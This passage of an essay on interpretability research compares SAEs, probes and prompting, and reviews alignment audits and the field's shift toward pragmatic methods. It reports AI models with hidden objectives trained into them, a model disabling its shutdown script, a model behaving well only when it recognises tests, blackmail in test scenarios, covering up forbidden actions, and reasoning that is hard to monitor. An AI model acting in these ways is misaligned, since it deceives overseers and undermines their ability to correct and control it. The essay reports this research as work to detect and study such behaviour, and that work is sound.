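| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

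SAEs steered much less well than prompting. They also did worse than subtracting one average from another, which takes almost no effort. But they steered better than linear probes, so the probe's success at detection doesn't carry over to every task. SAE detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to pick the latent, which suggests that much of the trouble lay in the descriptions. Even then, SAEs barely beat a classifier that only counts words, which scored 0.914.

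In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) addressed the problem of bad descriptions by matching latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's score but still fell short of prompting. The comparison with LoRA is inexact because they took its score from Wu and colleagues, who had used other concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on Wu's, perhaps because the new ones were simpler. Because the study kept only the best matches, it shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer a model well, but an engineer usually starts with a particular change to make and needs a latent for it.

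### Comparing SAEs with random ones

Despite these results, SAEs might still find a model's real concepts and just be bad at these tasks. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. They made some features much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. Four types of SAE reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found nearly every one and the others found almost none. Not every type of SAE failed this badly, but good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features.

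One test on real models compared normal SAEs with versions whose latents had to stay near randomly chosen directions. The restricted SAEs did almost as well on a standard measure of how interpretable the latents are (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with single latents (0.69 against 0.72). They did slightly better at changing specific facts in a model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because the restricted SAEs still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6 and reconstruction became much worse, although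 single-latent probing stayed close to normal. They presented their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Their evidence strongly supports the narrower point that a dictionary full of sensible-looking latents is weak evidence that the SAE has found what the model uses.

### Alignment audits

In all these tasks, researchers knew what they were looking for. Alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden, unwanted objectives, should suit interpretability better, because auditors can't train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of. Nanda told Marks he was particularly excited about this kind of task, partly because of a game Marks had helped run at Anthropic.

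Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judgement. For the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

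Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out its objective. One researcher using SAEs needed only 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, saw a latent for reward-model errors activate, and used it to find the invented documents. A second team with SAEs took 11 hours. A team that wasn't allowed SAEs succeeded in six hours, mostly by getting the model to produce suspicious phrases and searching the data for them. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

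The 90-minute solution is the most striking success for SAEs in any of these tests, but it is hard to know how much they contributed to it. The organisers had planned a single SAE team, and split it in two only after this researcher finished before most of the others were awake. A team without SAEs also beat a team with them. The clear difference between the winners and the losers was access to the training data, which contained explicit descriptions of the secret. Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search, which looks for documents similar in meaning to a query, could have replaced the SAE in the fastest solution. They also found queries for which SAEs worked and semantic search didn't.

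Four teams are too few to compare tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks and Conmy, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

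With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The next two best tools also generated varied prompts, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

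SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models, though they did help with particular behaviours. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with an SAE, and 15 with two of the prompting tools. It also succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer, in ordinary words, questions about another model's activations. Activation oracles were among the best interpretability tools overall, but they also did worse than the best prompting methods.

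The agent was part of the problem. On a model that cheated at programming problems, the SAE tool showed latents for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of interface to matter less as agents improve. Their SAE tool was also more limited than the one Anthropic's human auditors had. It showed the agent which latents were active on 50 generic prompts, whereas the researcher who won in 90 minutes chose the inputs and could trace a suspicious latent to the training documents that activated it.

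## Why did leading researchers turn to practical tests, and who disagreed?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than a linear probe, and announced that Nanda's team would put basic research on SAEs aside for a while. They kept SAEs as a tool and thought them promising for finding the causes of mysterious failures. But they believed the field had invested so much in SAEs because people hoped the technique would transform the rest of interpretability, and they no longer expected it to.

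They had also become less ambitious. Many people hoped SAEs would find the true set of concepts inside a model. Smith's team thought current SAEs were far from doing this, and wasn't sure such a set exists. A rough account of the model might still be enough to debug a failure or notice that the model is only pretending to behave well, and researchers can test whether a tool helps with tasks like these.

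Nanda was blunter in July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. He said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to get the guarantees some people wanted from interpretability. In 2023 he had already been fairly pessimistic about ruling out deception, and he now expected interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several. He said that even a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would be incredibly helpful.

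He also told Wiblin about an experiment in which his team had barely needed interpretability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the reasoning the model wrote out before acting and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team stopped there, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing for the fancier techniques. The fix may not work for every model. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

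### Letting a task decide

Nanda's team turned these lessons into a general approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. They gave two main reasons for the change. Newer models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had only theorised about, so there was more to study directly. Ambitious reverse engineering, including their own, had also disappointed them. They had spent the first half of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing what a given improvement would let anyone do.

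Their method, pragmatic interpretability, has four steps:

1. Start from a safety goal. Researchers work out how they could help the arrival of AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) go well, and pick a stepping stone, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from acting differently when someone tests them.
2. Choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks this goal. Researchers should ask whether success would really convince them that they had made progress.
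3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers should develop something more complicated only if these fail.
4. Let the result decide what to pursue. People may also start from curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that confirms the finding. If they can't find one, they should usually try something else.

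A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, so the team wants researchers to keep checking whether progress on a proxy task still means progress toward the goal.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user, and used the difference as a direction for evaluation awareness. When Lindsey's team subtracted this direction from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

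SAEs did not beat this, although a year earlier, Nanda's team would have predicted that they would help with such an abstract concept. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said, in stronger language, that the field's long effort at near-complete reverse engineering had been basically useless here.

The fix was only partial, and 8% may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The direction could also have represented concepts of misbehaviour, in which case steering with it would have caused some of the misbehaviour the tests found. Nanda's team doubted this but called it important to check. The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, but this is hard because the model can recognise text written by another language model.

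The example also doesn't fit the method neatly. Lindsey's team steered the model towards thinking it was in real use to see what would happen, and noticed that it blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. Steering with several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring the blackmail back, so the researchers had to explore further to understand why. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that. Nanda's team thought exploring this way worked for Lindsey because his team had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubted that it would work for most people.

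### How close is this to Casper's criterion?

Nanda's team named Casper among the people who had made these points earlier, and thanked him for comments on a draft. They gave Rohin Shah special credit for being right about many of the points well before the rest of the team.

The two approaches overlap a good deal, but they differ in what they ask of a piece of research.

| | Engineering criterion | Pragmatic interpretability |
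|---|---|---|
| What it judges | An interpretability tool | A research project, whether or not it uses interpretability |
| The task | Useful in itself | Informative about a safety goal, even if nobody needs it done today |
| Other methods | The tool must compete with them | Essential to compare if the project offers a method, less so if it offers an explanation |
| Exploration | Fine if labelled as such, with a plausible route to practical use | Fine for a limited time, followed by an objective test |
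| Toy models | Weak evidence about real ones | Acceptable with an unusually convincing link to a safety goal |

Nanda's team asks for less than Casper did in one respect. They let researchers validate an explanation of something relevant to safety by using it to make a nontrivial prediction that comes true. Casper would put this in the second of his five tiers, as basic science.

The team also goes further than Casper, who wanted interpretability tools to outperform other methods in fair comparisons. Nanda's team is happy for other methods to do better, as long as somebody solves the problem. In Casper's parable about the mislabelled photographs, they would tell Alice to try Bob's idea first. The team doesn't count the evaluation-awareness result as mechanistic interpretability, because Lindsey's team used the model's internals to control it, not mainly to understand it.

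### Is full understanding still worth attempting?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the writer Laura Hiscott had gone further than Nanda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that nobody should expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They preferred to work from the top down, studying patterns of activity across many neurons.

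Nanda's team agrees that complete understanding is out of reach for now, but disagrees that looking for structure is a mistake. They think a network contains some legible structure that drives the most important parts of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress in understanding the structure but little in understanding the rules of thumb. The direction for evaluation awareness fits both sides' views, since it summarises activity across many neurons and doesn't explain how the model computes it.

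Leo Gao of OpenAI thought people were giving up on full understanding too early. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he posted four days after Nanda's team published, he compared full understanding to having a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by having the program print a few values at a time, but this takes many experiments and can mislead. A debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao expected full understanding to help in the same way when two explanations of a model, one being that it is scheming, predict the same outward behaviour. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of AI.

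Gao agreed that researchers need feedback, but he wants to get it by testing the explanations themselves, for example with stricter versions of the replacement test that Nanda and Shlegeris argued about in 2023. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can think of, which Gao takes to mean that there is plenty of room to measure progress. Nanda's team had already spent months improving numbers whose meaning they didn't know, and would rather judge ambitious work by what it lets people do.

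Gao did report progress. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, for sentences like the one about Mary and John, includes more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words and have 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this in new models they had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao guessed they could extend the technique to existing models.

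One reader replied that a human can't fully understand a system that has absorbed so much of the world's detail. If Gao only wanted more reliable answers than other methods give, this reader didn't see why he called his programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another reader made probably the strongest case for Gao's side. Pragmatic tools mostly look for a signal of bad behaviour, and if developers then use that signal to correct the model, they may train it to hide the signal. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause, and might be harder to fool. This is still a hope, but it is a reason to want more than a tool that does best on today's tests.

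Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), offered the ambitious camp a different kind of encouragement. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which Ngo had listed in 2023 among the field's fundamental discoveries. Cammarata, who with Olah found the circuit that first illustrated the idea, now thinks they misread it. He argues that most neurons have one main job, with offshoots into related ones, and that researchers can study them directly. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% have one main job and only 2–4% remain a mystery. (They count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

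If Cammarata is right, the failures of SAEs are weaker evidence against reverse engineering as a whole, because researchers may not have needed SAEs. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. He has also shown that neurons are readable, but not yet that reading them helps anyone do something. Casper made the same complaint about the dog neuron.

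### Can a task measure understanding?

Richard Ngo worried less about particular techniques than about how Nanda's team chose its research. The team wanted work that would be useful within about ten years. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within a decade. Like the example of electricity he gave in 2023, these are cases of research that happened to succeed. He also felt that much of AI safety had given up on solving the central problem, though he later clarified that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than the other work he had in mind.

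Shah answered that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, and that incremental methods could determine whether a catastrophe happens. Ngo didn't deny that they might help, but he thought that would take luck, and he wanted principled work whose success people could recognise in advance. Better benchmarks for SAEs can't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether incremental work can make advanced AI safe.

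Nanda's team conceded that some researchers should follow their curiosity into basic science, though they disagreed among themselves about how many. They argued that too many people already do this because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to join should probably choose something more practical.

Other researchers, under the name actionable interpretability, take a position close to Casper's and want practical use to be a criterion of success for the whole field. The main objection to them, and to Nanda's team, is that researchers can succeed at a task without understanding anything. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, makes a version of this argument. It says that interpretability research has overhead that simpler methods avoid, and that if it must also beat those methods, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it explained anything. The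 essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the metric.

The evaluation-awareness result supports the premise, because Lindsey's team succeeded despite having a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet. Nanda's team replies that researchers can choose tasks that do require understanding, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving someone, or discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into it. But choosing such tasks well is difficult. Nanda's team acknowledges that some of the winning solutions in Anthropic's auditing game amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious documents.

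Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the pursuit of understanding partly by pointing to its uses. He thinks it is unfair to say that interpretability has produced no major innovations. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of looking inside image classifiers to build a better one, and the discovery of induction heads later helped people improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Potts also mentions better steering and better vision models. This is a good answer to the charge that understanding never has practical uses, but it is less helpful to people who want interpretability for safety, since most of his examples made AI more capable. Nanda's team also lists Potts among the people who influenced its change of approach, so one can defend understanding and still want practical tests.

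### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long worked mainly towards a full account of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account had proved difficult to reach, while translating activations into readable text was going better. The team kept some basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training.

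Lindsey's other reasons concerned the models' behavior and reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

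This last reason complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Nanda's team solved the shutdown puzzle by reading what the model wrote, and Nanda warned Wiblin at the time that this method was fragile. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading what they write will no longer be as strong a baseline, and tools that read activations could become competitive without improving.

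*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described one such tool. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool also beat the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark, and could succeed without the training data that had mattered so much in the earlier auditing game.

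However, the training does not directly require the descriptions to be true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses this tool as an example of failing on both counts, because the model that writes the descriptions can make things up, and nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

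Anthropic hasn't abandoned SAEs either. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, much as Nanda had recommended them for exploring the unexpected. It also calls them unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many about things like syntax. In one project, researchers averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language model judge preferred the resulting latents as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary SAEs.

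Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
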